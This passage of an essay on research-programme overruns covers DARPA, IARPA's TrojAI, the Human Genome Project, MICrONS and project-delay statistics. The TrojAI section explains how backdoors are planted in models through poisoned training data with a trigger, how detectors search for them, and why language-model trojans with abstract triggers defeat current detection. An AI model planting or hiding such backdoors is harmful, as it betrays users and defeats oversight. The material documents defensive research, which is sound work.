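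Under this pressure Martin, the company in charge of the vehicle, concentrated on the abilities that the next milestone required and put less work into general ones. One of its programs treated the ground as flat. Another company's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so its engineers couldn't test it in a parking lot. Regular demonstrations exposed the vehicle's failings early, but they also pushed the engineers to write software that could do little beyond passing the next demonstration. A funder who looked only at the milestones could have mistaken this for progress towards a general driving system.

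Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, thought that general-purpose AI had been too ambitious from the start, and he redirected the Strategic Computing programme towards computer systems for particular military uses. Congress cut DARPA's budget by $47.5 million at the end of that year. Managers later drafted, but never released, a plan for a second phase that listed "machine intelligence" under "software" instead of separately. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in annual reports and testimony to Congress after 1988, and by 1990 it had dropped the AI goals. A high-performance computing initiative took over the parts of the programme that had worked.

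The main goal was replaced, so no overrun can be calculated for it. The vehicle, which DARPA had promised for the early 1990s, is a partial exception. *ARPA and SCI* treats the research as an ancestor of the DARPA Grand Challenge, a later contest for driverless vehicles that helped start the self-driving car industry. By 2018 Waymo was carrying passengers in Arizona, roughly 25 years after DARPA's date. Counting this as keeping the promise is generous, because the cars were civilian and came from a different organisation.

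The programme had smaller successes in speech recognition and language understanding. It also used a subsidised service that made experimental chips for researchers within about two months. An expert system called DART helped plan logistics for the 1991 Gulf War. According to DARPA's director at the time, who was not a neutral judge, DART repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI within months.

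Accounts differ on why the central goal failed. Salisbury attributes the failure to both budget cuts and the lack of progress. *ARPA and SCI* puts nearly all the blame on the state of the technology, and I think the arrival of the computers is the best evidence for that view.

If money or management had been the main obstacle, at least some of the AI software should have improved once the machines did. But even the improved machines were thousands of times too slow by the standards of later AI, and the methods that could have used more power were not yet practical. The planners had therefore left out some of the components they needed, and a dependency chart could not have included them because nobody had thought of them yet.

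The original schedule may not have been a sincere forecast. Severo Ornstein and his co-authors wrote in 1984 that the programme combined naivety and optimism with a "regrettable tendency to exaggerate in scientific proposals". Roland and Shiman asked DARPA staff to name one programme document that could be taken at face value, and the staff couldn't. The two historians concluded that DARPA had built an elaborate plan to sell the programme and that daily work bore little resemblance to it.

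### Explainable AI: tests without a pass mark

DARPA's Explainable AI programme had the more modest aim of building AI systems that could explain their decisions to their users. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the plan to prospective researchers and gave two examples of such users: an analyst who has to decide which items flagged by a system deserve attention, and an operator who has to decide which missions to give an autonomous drone. Both need to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

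The schedule ran from spring 2017 to spring 2021. In the first phase, until late 2018, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it chose, while a separate evaluator designed common tests. In the second phase, all the teams would take the common tests, improve their systems and take the tests again. Gunning expected about 8 to 12 teams, each receiving $800,000 to $2 million a year. Another team would summarise psychological theories of explanation within 12 months and, within 24 months, turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work.

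Gunning listed five things to measure:

- whether users found an explanation clear and useful
- whether they understood the system well enough to predict what it would do
- whether they performed their own task better
- whether they trusted the system to the right degree
- whether they could find and correct its errors, which counted as "extra credit"

The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning methods for comparison, but Gunning set no score that a team had to reach on any of the five measures. His chart of existing methods ranked them by accuracy and explainability, and he marked the explainability scale as "notional". The formal milestones were demonstrations, reports and software, so a team could complete them all on time even if its explanations did not improve users' understanding.

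The psychological work produced a long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, with chapters on theories of explanation and on testing systems with human participants. It appeared online in February 2019, some months after the planned date for the final report on theories. DARPA may have received it earlier, so the report was not necessarily late.

One team, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), found in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many agents trained by trial and error looked capable but were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. The team also found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them. These findings bear on the second and fourth of Gunning's measures, because a user with a wrong picture of a system can't predict its behaviour or know when to trust it.

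Druce and colleagues also concluded that researchers have to tailor an explanation closely to the situation. This is hard to reconcile with the plan for a general model of what makes an explanation good. If the standard changes with the user and the task, success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. This was only one team, and others may have had better results.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran for four years, as planned. Its central goals had no numerical thresholds, so DARPA could not have declared them met or missed on any particular date.

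### TrojAI's numerical target

IARPA set a threshold for TrojAI. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and can switch on with a particular trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained model works normally, but it reads a real stop sign as a speed-limit sign when somebody puts a yellow sticky note on it.

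Research teams had to write software that would inspect a finished model and give the probability that it contained a trojan. The software could not see the model's training data, and no human could help it during the test. IARPA scored each answer with the log score:

log score = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A perfect answer scores 0. A detector that always says 50% scores 0.693, which is the result of guessing when half the models contain trojans. The scoring penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a detector that gives the correct answer only a 1% probability scores 4.6. The target in each stage was an average score below about 0.347, half the score for guessing. A detector that always gave the correct answer a 71% probability would meet the target.

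The programme was to last 24 months, but IARPA gave no dates for the stages within it. There could be one or more stages, and the next, harder stage could begin once the teams reached the target for the current one. This avoided the main weakness of the Strategic Computing plan, because no stage depended on a breakthrough by a fixed date. If progress was slow, the teams would complete fewer stages in the 24 months.

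### The early rounds

TrojAI started in 2020, and the teams met the first target that summer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and its *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced the result on 3 August. NIST then ran the successful programs on a second set of models that the teams could not test against. The best programs from two teams scored 0.225 and 0.281, well within the target, while those from two other teams scored 0.399 and 0.414 and missed it. NIST took this as a sign that the teams collectively had not just tuned their software to the first set, though two of the four may have done so to some extent.

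Three more rounds on image classifiers followed within months. By 24 February 2021, the programme had moved on to models that judge whether a text is positive or negative (NIST, *Round5 is Now Live*, 2021). The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team did well in all of rounds 2 to 4. According to notes accompanying a copy of its code, which a user called jiachengyu posted online, the team's round 2 scores were 0.32 on the test models and 0.38 on the second set. If those figures are right, it met the target on only one of the two sets.

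In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe how evaluators tested detectors from each of these rounds on models from the others. Most detectors did much worse outside their own round. One team's round 3 detector did well on round 3 models but poorly on those from rounds 2 and 4, although all were image classifiers. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' detectors became more general over time, but even its round 4 submissions did only reasonably well on round 3 models. Teams therefore partly had to solve the problem again each round, which makes meeting the target four times less of an achievement than it sounds.

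IARPA later changed the main measure because teams were spending a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, for example by avoiding values near 0% or 100%, which improved the log score without improving detection. The new measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One of the teams that missed the round 1 target on the second set of models had a ROC-AUC of 0.895 on that set, which looks much better than its log score. Reese and colleagues give a sensible reason for the change, but like a rebaselining, the change makes later results hard to compare with the original target.

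### What changed during the extension

In 2022, IARPA extended TrojAI to cover more kinds of AI and to repair models as well as inspect them. The research teams finished in December 2024, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The first round used models from June 2020, so the work took four and a half to five years instead of two, an overrun of 125% to 150% of the planned time.

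That figure is misleading. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) says that the agency expanded the two-year effort to continue the work, and much of the extra time went on tasks outside the original plan. A smaller delay, of about a year, looks more genuine. SIGNAL Media reported that the evaluators expected to finish early in 2025 with a report, but the final report is dated 23 January 2026. Some of that year may have been spent deciding whether to release it, which was still uncertain at the time of the SIGNAL interview.

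The 2019 call included six example stages, and IARPA said it would settle the details as the work went on. The table compares those stages with the programme's actual tests.

| Example stages in 2019 | Tests by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, with trojans in 50% or 2% of the models | Image classifiers from 2020, and object detectors from 2022 |
| Audio classifiers, with trojans in 2% | No audio or speech models |
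| Text classifiers, with trojans in 2% | Text models from 2021, and large language models from 2024 |
| No repair of models | Repair of image classifiers and large language models from 2024 |

The 2% cases matter because trojans are presumably rare in practice. If a detector were right 90% of the time about both clean and trojaned models, then among 1,000 models with 20 trojans it would catch 18 and raise 98 false alarms. Over the whole programme, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of which contained trojans, so they can't have tested the rare case much. False alarms were still a persistent problem. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, and detectors flagged these "natural trojans" as if an attacker had planted them.

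The tests on large language models were also much smaller. In the first round, teams had 1,000 example models to learn from, and NIST tested their software on 100 others. In the language-model round of April 2024 there were only 12 of each, which made the scores very imprecise. IARPA had reduced the number of examples to make the task more realistic, but large models are also expensive to produce.

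### Repairing models

For repair, the evaluators used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the trojan's success rate removed × share of the model's normal performance kept

If a trigger works 90% of the time before the repair and 30% afterwards, the repair has cut its success rate by two-thirds. If the model also keeps 95% of its normal performance, fidelity is 2/3 × 0.95, or about 0.63.

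The final report includes a leaderboard from December 2024 for repairing language models. The best score was 0.52, and an entry under the name of NIST's example code scored 0.45. The evaluators counted a clean model as fully free of trojans, so on a set split evenly between clean and trojaned models, a program that returned every model unchanged would score 0.5, almost as high as the best entry. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem, although they found some repair methods promising.

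### How close TrojAI came to interpretability

TrojAI did not require detectors to explain anything. Its 2019 call excluded any method in which software explains a model to a person who then makes the decision, though teams could use explanation tools while developing their detectors. The teams worked mostly on two approaches, both of which can find a trojan without anyone understanding how the model works. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. It needs more computing power and was arguably more successful.

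The evaluators tried some interpretability methods near the end. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could detect trojan behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers. Their success depended heavily on how the attacker had inserted the trojan. Sparse autoencoders are designed to split that activity into separate meaningful features, but it was difficult to isolate a trojan with them without labelled examples, which a defender looking for an unknown trojan usually does not have.

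Reese and colleagues judge that TrojAI achieved its core objectives. The record supports this for the image classifiers that IARPA had in mind in 2019, where teams reached the numerical target in the first year, but the judgement is much less convincing for the models people were using by the end. The final report describes large language models as a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods as obsolete for them, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. When IARPA issued its call in May 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was three months old. By the end of the programme, developers were building models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Reese and colleagues write that models are growing faster than defences are being developed.

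## Records of programmes that met their dates

Some large research programmes have done much better than the Human Brain Project and Strategic Computing at reaching their original goals on time. The Human Genome Project finished more than two years early, and a team mapping a tiny piece of mouse brain released its data roughly on schedule. Two successes can't show how often such programmes finish on time, but they help explain why some do, because their main goals were different in kind from simulating a brain.

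### The Human Genome Project's dates

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, and sequencing it means reading the order of its bases, the chemical letters of DNA. The human genome is about three billion bases long. In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy planned to spend about $200 million a year for about 15 years, starting in October 1990.

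The agencies set detailed goals for the first five years only. Researchers would map landmarks along the chromosomes, practise on other species and cut the cost of sequencing to 50 cents per base. The agencies planned to sequence only 10 million human bases in that time, a third of one percent of the total, so nearly all the sequencing could wait until it was cheaper.

The agencies replaced this plan in 1993, two years before it ran out. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins and Galas reported that work towards the first goals was on schedule or ahead. They also warned that sequencing was too slow to finish the whole genome by 2005 without an immediate $100 million a year for better technology. Funding for 1993 was $170.6 million, against a projected need of $218.9 million.

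The Human Genome Project Information Archive's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* attributes the 1993 revision to unexpected progress, but the project had fallen behind on two of its original goals. Collins and Galas dropped a target of 600 trainees a year as "unattainable". They also moved the deadline for a map with a landmark every 100,000 bases from 1995 to 1998. The archive records the map as achieved in October 1998, after eight years instead of five, an overrun of 60%.

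The dates for the human genome sequence itself moved earlier. The table draws on announcements by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that led the US work, including *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

| When the leaders set the dates | Draft due | Finished sequence due |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | No date | End of 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | December 2001 | End of 2003 |
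| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| Actual date | 26 June 2000 | 14 April 2003 |

The draft human genome was about 18 months ahead of the 1998 plan but slightly behind the 1999 one. It was also rough, and NHGRI later counted about 150,000 gaps in it. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* reported that scientists had put in order fragments covering 97% of the genome and sequenced more than 85% of them, with varying accuracy. Some geneticists dismissed the announcement as public relations, and politics did affect the timing. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, the White House wanted a happy ending before the presidential election.

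Measured to April 2003, the Human Genome Project took 12.5 years, 17% less than the planned 15. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and Congress had expected about $3 billion. Both cost figures cover only US spending and include the maps, other species' genomes and research on ethics. NHGRI puts the worldwide cost of producing the human sequence itself at between $500 million and $1 billion.

### Why the sequence came early

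By March 1999, more than eight years after the Human Genome Project began, researchers had finished sequencing 260 million bases, or close to 10% of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. They finished the rest in four more years, though at their earlier average pace it would have taken until the 2070s or later.

Collins and Galas had asked for a sequencing capacity of 50 million bases a year by 1998, and by November 2002 laboratories could finish more than 1,400 million a year. A count of completed units is therefore a poor forecast unless one also tracks how fast the rate of completion is changing.

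Falling costs made the higher rate affordable. Before the 1998 plan, the project's lead scientists told NHGRI that sequencing cost about 50 cents per base. They were optimistic about the 2005 date, but several could not see how the cost would halve again. The average fell to 20 to 30 cents by March 1999 and to under 9 cents by November 2002. At those prices, the cost of sequencing three billion bases fell from about $1.5 billion to less than $270 million. The doubters had been too pessimistic, the opposite of the error in many other cases. Collins credited economies of scale in an interview for The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*.

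More money could also speed up sequencing. Laboratories can read different stretches of DNA at the same time, so a new laboratory adds to the total without waiting for the others. The builders of DARPA's self-driving vehicle could not speed up their work this way, because they needed software that nobody knew how to write.

The public project also faced competition from Celera Genomics, a private company led by Craig Venter, which announced in spring 1998 that it would largely finish the genome within three years. Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* describes the public project's leaders as "blindsided" and says they spent the summer rethinking their schedule. Within days of Celera's launch, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, raised its laboratory's share of the genome from one-sixth to one-third.

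When the project's leaders brought the draft forward again in March 1999, they credited the efficiency of their pilot phase, while some researchers credited the race with Celera, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*. Both explanations are plausible. NHGRI (1998) described the new plan as the product of a year and a half of work, so the planning began well before Celera's announcement. The announcement also could not by itself have made sequencing cheap. But competition from Celera probably explains much of the hurry to publish a draft, and it clearly brought in money.

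### What "complete" meant in 2003

NHGRI called a sequence finished if it had fewer than one error per 10,000 bases and no gaps except where existing technology could not reliably read the DNA. The 2003 sequence covered 99% of the part of the genome that contains genes, and fewer than 400 gaps remained.

yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* puts the sequenced share of the whole genome lower, at just over 92%. A later group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, published the first gapless human sequence in 2022. Measured to that date, the work took more than 31 years, about 110% longer than the 15 years planned.

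The 2003 definition was still reasonable. Researchers had already met it for one chromosome in 1999, so the leaders did not invent it at the end to declare success. They also exceeded the formal goal of finishing 95% of the gene-containing part. The missing stretches seemed to contain very few genes, and filling them in required new technology, not more of the same work. Blue Brain, by contrast, did not define "mission accomplished" until its last year.

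### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (January 2015) invited proposals for a five-year, three-phase programme in connectomics, the mapping of every connection between the neurons in a brain or a piece of one. Researchers would study circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and use what they learned to write better machine-learning software.

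The programme received its funding in 2016. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that IARPA had recruited three teams and wanted to reverse-engineer one cubic millimetre of brain, about the size of a grain of sand. The first phase called for a thousandth of that volume. Sebastian Seung of Princeton, one of the lead scientists, recalled in Medical Xpress' *Scientists unveil brain wiring diagram* (2021) that a member of his laboratory had thought even this smaller goal was impossible.

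Seung's group, with the Allen Institute and Baylor College of Medicine, released the full cubic millimetre in August 2021, about five years after the funding began. The main scientific paper took until April 2025. In it, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe the work in stages:

1. At Baylor, researchers recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos.
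2. The Allen Institute cut the same piece of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices. Staff supervised the cutting around the clock for 12 days, and five electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices.
3. At Princeton, software aligned the images, traced the cells through them and marked the synapses.
4. People and further software corrected the errors in the tracing, which they call proofreading.

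The result contains more than 200,000 cells and about 524 million synapses. Its dimensions in the living brain were 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm, or roughly 0.93 cubic millimetres, which is close enough to count as one cubic millimetre.

Proofreading was much further from complete. By September 2024 the team had made more than a million corrections, all in the larger of the map's two parts. It had separated 84,035 neurons from one another there, but had proofread the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, of only 1,433 (1.7%). Some of those axons were incomplete.

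Bae and colleagues report that an axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections and that a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that pace, correcting the axons of the remaining 82,600 or so neurons would take roughly 300 to 4,000 person-years. Better software should reduce this a great deal, and many research questions can be answered without correcting every axon.

Without that work, the map is useful only for some purposes. Software traced the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals, so well that 99% of the incoming connections Bae and colleagues checked were correct. It traced axons much less reliably. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* examined more than 10,000 pairs of neurons that seemed to share at least four connections. About 97% were errors in which the software had merged separate cells, so a scientist who trusted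 the raw map would have found many strong connections that did not exist.

MICrONS met its date for the volume of tissue, but a fully checked wiring diagram of that tissue is still unfinished. Anyone calculating an overrun has to choose which of the two to measure, as with the genome.

### The fly brain

The fly brain project got much further with its checking. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps all 139,255 neurons of one adult fruit fly and about 54.5 million synapses between them. Scientists, paid proofreaders and volunteers corrected the tracing by hand, which took about 33 person-years.

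Size accounts for much of the difference from the mouse. The MICrONS sample has more than 50 times the volume of a fly brain. A typical neuron in the fly brain has less than a millimetre of fibre in total, while the longest excitatory axon that proofreaders followed in the mouse sample ran 18.9 mm. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to the work involved.

Even the fly map has large gaps. Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach only 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses to a proofread neuron, because most of the others sit on tiny detached twigs. Raising that share to 50% would require checking more than 700,000 other fragments, so they expect real improvement to come from better images and software. They argue that the map already captures nearly all connections of ten or more synapses, though it misses some weaker ones.

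They are also careful with the word "connectome", which means a complete wiring diagram. They write that their map "arguably crosses the threshold", but concede that one could reasonably insist on including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. They compare the term with "genome", which can mean all of an organism's DNA or at least all of its genes. Someone has to decide how much is enough in a mapping project too, but its makers can at least state what percentage is missing, which nobody can do for the understanding of a brain.

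### Why counting helps

The difference between countable mapping goals and uncountable goals of understanding does not fully explain these records, because brain simulation projects can also count their progress. Blue Brain reported how many neurons it had modelled, and the number grew impressively.

Blue Brain had no agreed way to tell whether each simulated neuron was good enough. A proofreader can compare an axon with the microscope images, and a laboratory can sequence the same DNA again, but nobody could check a simulated neuron in a similar way without knowing how much detail it needed. Sequencing laboratories also had a working method from the start and mainly had to make it cheaper. A more careful explanation is that researchers can predict fairly well when they will reach a goal if it consists of many similar units and they already know how to complete and check one.

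MICrONS offers a good test of this idea, since the map and the understanding shared a budget, a set of researchers and a five-year term. If the explanation is right, the map should have arrived roughly on time and the understanding should have fallen short, and both happened. The 2015 call aimed for software with "human-like proficiency" at complex tasks, such as learning to recognise something from a single example. IARPA's closing account, *MICrONS*, lists the cubic millimetre of data, algorithms that were more robust to noise in difficult images, and a first demonstration, in mid-2019, that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could outperform the state of the art. These results are real but much more modest than the original aim.

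IARPA had planned a machine-learning test at the end of every phase, so the software goal did not fail for lack of measurement. The tests could show how well an algorithm performed, but researchers still did not know how the cortex computes. A test score is therefore less useful for setting a date than a count of repeatable work. Scores can lead to dates that are too late as well as too early, since some AI benchmarks were passed years before forecasters expected.

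### The map as a promise of understanding

One objection is that the public paid for the promised benefits of these programmes, not just for maps. In 1990, NIH and the Department of Energy wrote that the genome project would help scientists understand and eventually treat many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. At the launch of full-scale sequencing in 1999, Vice President Al Gore spoke of cures for "what are currently medical mysteries". IARPA was even more explicit that it wanted the brain map to build better AI. On this view, these programmes look punctual only because their leaders judged them by the maps, which were easier to deliver than the benefits.

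The objection is fair as a criticism of how officials promoted the projects. When the sequence was finished in 2003, Collins said the promised medical advances could "now be significantly accelerated", which implies that most were still to come. Scientists had identified more than 1,400 disease genes by then, up from fewer than 100 in 1990. That is good progress, but curing a disease takes much more than knowing which gene causes it.

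The genome project does less to weaken the claim about dates, because it is good evidence that planners can schedule a map but poor evidence that they can schedule what the map is for. Its planners set a year for the sequence and said only that treatments would come "eventually", so they could finish on time without having delivered any treatments. Markram, by contrast, set dates for the simulated brain itself. IARPA gave both of its goals the same five years, and the goal that depended on understanding fell short.

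A much larger project will test the first half of that. The US BRAIN Initiative is working towards a map of an entire mouse brain, about 500 times the volume of the earlier sample, through CONNECTS, a programme that grew out of MICrONS. The BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says only that this will take many years. Checking axons by hand at the current rate would not be feasible on that scale, so the date depends heavily on how quickly the labour per axon falls. Researchers can track the labour per axon during the project, as the genome project did with its cost per base.

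## Statistics of delay across many projects

Estimating how late projects typically run requires records of many finished projects, with delay measured the same way in each. The large datasets cover spacecraft, computer systems and weapons. The builders of these usually knew more about how to reach their goal than the Human Brain Project did about how to simulate a brain, so the average delays in these datasets probably underestimate delays in the most ambitious research.

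### Space missions

Ansar and Flyvbjerg compared actual with estimated durations for 122 NASA missions and 15 SpaceX projects. They had cost data for 118 and 16.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Share that ran late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Median schedule overrun | 34.8% | 28.8% |
| Mean cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |

The median is the overrun of the middle project when all the projects are ranked by lateness. The means are higher because a few very late projects raise them.

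SpaceX's schedule overruns look smaller, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.48). If the two organisations were equally optimistic, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Ansar and Flyvbjerg warn that a sample of 15 may be too small to reveal a real difference.

SpaceX finished projects much faster than NASA, but it also promised earlier dates. On average, SpaceX promised a project in about three years and took four, while NASA promised one in about four years and took six or seven.

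Ansar and Flyvbjerg think SpaceX's short schedules are mostly strategic. Elon Musk, its founder, has announced very optimistic dates at several companies, and they argue that he does so to motivate staff and attract customers and investors. Musk has said that a delay at one Tesla factory would cost more than a billion dollars a month in lost revenue. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a founder who sincerely believed his dates would have much the same record.

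The cost figures are harder to compare. NASA's contracts with SpaceX had fixed prices, and Ansar and Flyvbjerg could see only what customers paid, so their figures exclude any extra costs that SpaceX absorbed. Similarly, a research funder that pays a fixed grant may see no cost overrun even when the work is years late.

### Information technology and heavy tails

In *Double Whammy*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) studied 1,471 information technology (IT) projects worth $241 billion. The average schedule overrun was 55%, close to NASA's, and the average cost overrun was 27%. But 17% of the projects went more than 48% over budget, and their average overrun of 197% is enough to account for the entire average cost overrun.

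If ten projects have budgets of $1 million each, and nine cost exactly $1 million while the tenth costs $9 million, the average ratio of actual to planned cost is 1.8, although the median is 1.0.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found the same mean and median in 4,677 real IT projects. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

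Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed: extreme values are rare, but common enough to have a large effect on the average. Human height is different, because nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else and one more person hardly changes the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the tail of their data with a power law:

share of projects above x = share above x₀ × (x ÷ x₀)^−(α − 1)

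Here x is the ratio of the actual figure to the planned one, x₀ is the point where the tail begins, and α sets how quickly the tail thins. A lower α means more extreme cases. For costs, they estimated α at 2.3, with the tail beginning at twice the budget. For schedules, using data on 962 projects, they estimated α at 3.3, with the tail beginning at 1.08 times the planned duration. The next table applies the formula to both.

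| Multiple of the tail's starting point | Share of tail projects above it, cost | Share of tail projects above it, schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |

Of projects that cost more than twice their budget, about one in 20 costs more than 20 times its budget. Of projects that run more than 8% late, only about one in 200 takes more than 10.8 times as long as planned.

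When α lies between 2 and 3, the average exists but the variance is infinite, so one new extreme overrun can shift the average of even a large sample. When α is above 3, both are finite. The average schedule overrun is therefore a steadier basis for forecasts than the average cost overrun. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data also suggest that extreme cost overruns don't bring equally extreme delays. The 17% of projects with the worst cost overruns were on average 68% late, not much more than the 55% for the whole sample.

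The shape of the schedule tail is less certain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' test could not rule out a power law, which is weaker than showing that the data follow one. They also cite Little, who studied 106 software projects at one company and found that they took twice as long as planned on average. Little thought his data followed a lognormal distribution, which also has a long right tail.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the extremes in cost by pointing to dependencies between components, which also made DARPA's Strategic Computing plan fragile. They simulated a system of 300 components. About half had no connections, most of the rest affected one to five others, one affected 25 and another affected 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget and passed its overrun on to every component that depended on it, directly or through others. The total costs were consistent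 with a power law with α of 2.5, close to the α for real projects. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues had built in the two highly connected components and taken the largest possible overrun from their own data, so the simulation shows only that dependencies could produce such a tail.

Published averages for software also depend heavily on which projects a survey includes and how it averages them. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported an average cost overrun of 89% in its widely quoted Chaos Report, whereas *A review of surveys on software effort estimation* puts the average in other surveys at 30–40%. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, academics objected that Standish's sample leaned towards failures, and its figures are averages of only the projects that overran. If half of all projects finish on time and the other half finish 80% late, this method gives an average overrun of 80%, while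 averaging over all the projects gives 40%.

### Research and development

The first classic studies of development work were of weapons. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962), of the RAND Corporation, compared early predictions of when ten weapons systems would become operational with the actual dates. All ten were late, by two years on average. The ratio of actual to predicted time ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 and averaged 1.5, an overrun of 50%.

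Marshall and Meckling chose dates that made the errors as small as was reasonable, so the true average may be higher. None of the ten systems had its spending held below the original plan, so a shortage of money did not cause the delays.

More ambitious projects had less accurate estimates. Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to sort 22 systems by the size of the technical advance. The latest estimate of production cost averaged 1.3 to 1.4 times the earliest one for small advances and 3.4 to 5.0 times for large advances, depending on how they adjusted for inflation and output. They say predicted dates were also less accurate for ambitious projects, but give no breakdown.

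*Overruns and Errors in Estimating Development Cost, Time, and Outcome* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) quotes similar cost ratios of 1.3 for small advances and 4.2 for large ones. These also come from RAND's work of the late 1950s, so they provide little independent confirmation.

The RAND figures don't transfer directly to scientific research because Marshall and Meckling studied what they called operational development, the work of turning already tested ideas into useful equipment. They excluded the discovery of new principles, but not because they thought it was more predictable.

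The military also seldom accepted weaker performance, so technical trouble usually led to delay or extra cost. The Human Brain Project instead kept roughly to its dates and gave up the full simulation. Judged on time alone, it would look far more punctual than almost any of the ten weapons systems. Williamson, in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, describes a form of descoping in weapons buying too, with a strong chance that the military will end up with fewer units than it first contracted for.

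Marshall and Meckling thought a forecast means little unless it covers cost, performance and time together. An engineer who says something is "technically feasible" is almost always right, given enough money and time, and a team can nearly always meet a date if nobody has specified how good the result must be.

Industrial laboratories had similar trouble predicting costs. Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, analysed 144 projects in five commercial laboratories. In one chemical laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their estimates, and 75% cost no more than 2.4 times their estimates. Projects suggested by customers cost 1.27 times their estimates on average, compared with 2.20 times for those suggested by the laboratory's staff. Meadows and Marquis thought staff tended to propose harder problems.

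They also tried to correct the estimates with the best formula they could fit to past results. Even in the laboratory with the most accurate forecasts, the corrected estimates explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs. A standard correction can remove the average optimism from a set of forecasts, but it does little to identify which projects will go badly.

An older study by Rubin, cited by Meadows and Marquis, suggests that better scheduling may help. It covered 37 government-sponsored development projects, 20 of which used PERT, a method of charting which tasks depend on which others. Overruns occurred in 40% of the PERT projects and 71% of the rest. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the difference may have arisen because better-run laboratories were more likely to use PERT.

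These studies are old and their samples are small. Even Peck and Scherer's book, *The weapons acquisition process* (1962), drew mainly on 12 weapons programmes and seven commercial products. None of these studies covers ordinary research grants, which would more closely match a laboratory's scientific goals.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a way to use such records to correct a new plan. Reference class forecasting ignores the plan's details and starts from how similar projects turned out, an approach that psychologists call the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had proposed the idea in the 1970s as a remedy for the planning fallacy. It has three steps:

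1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of their outcomes, for example by listing their overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its forecast accordingly.

In an invented example, a team plans a four-year project and finds ten comparable projects, which overran by 0, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 75, 100 and 200%. The median overrun is 35%, so the team has about an even chance of finishing within 5.4 years. Eight of the ten overran by 75% or less, so a funder who wants 80% confidence should allow seven years.

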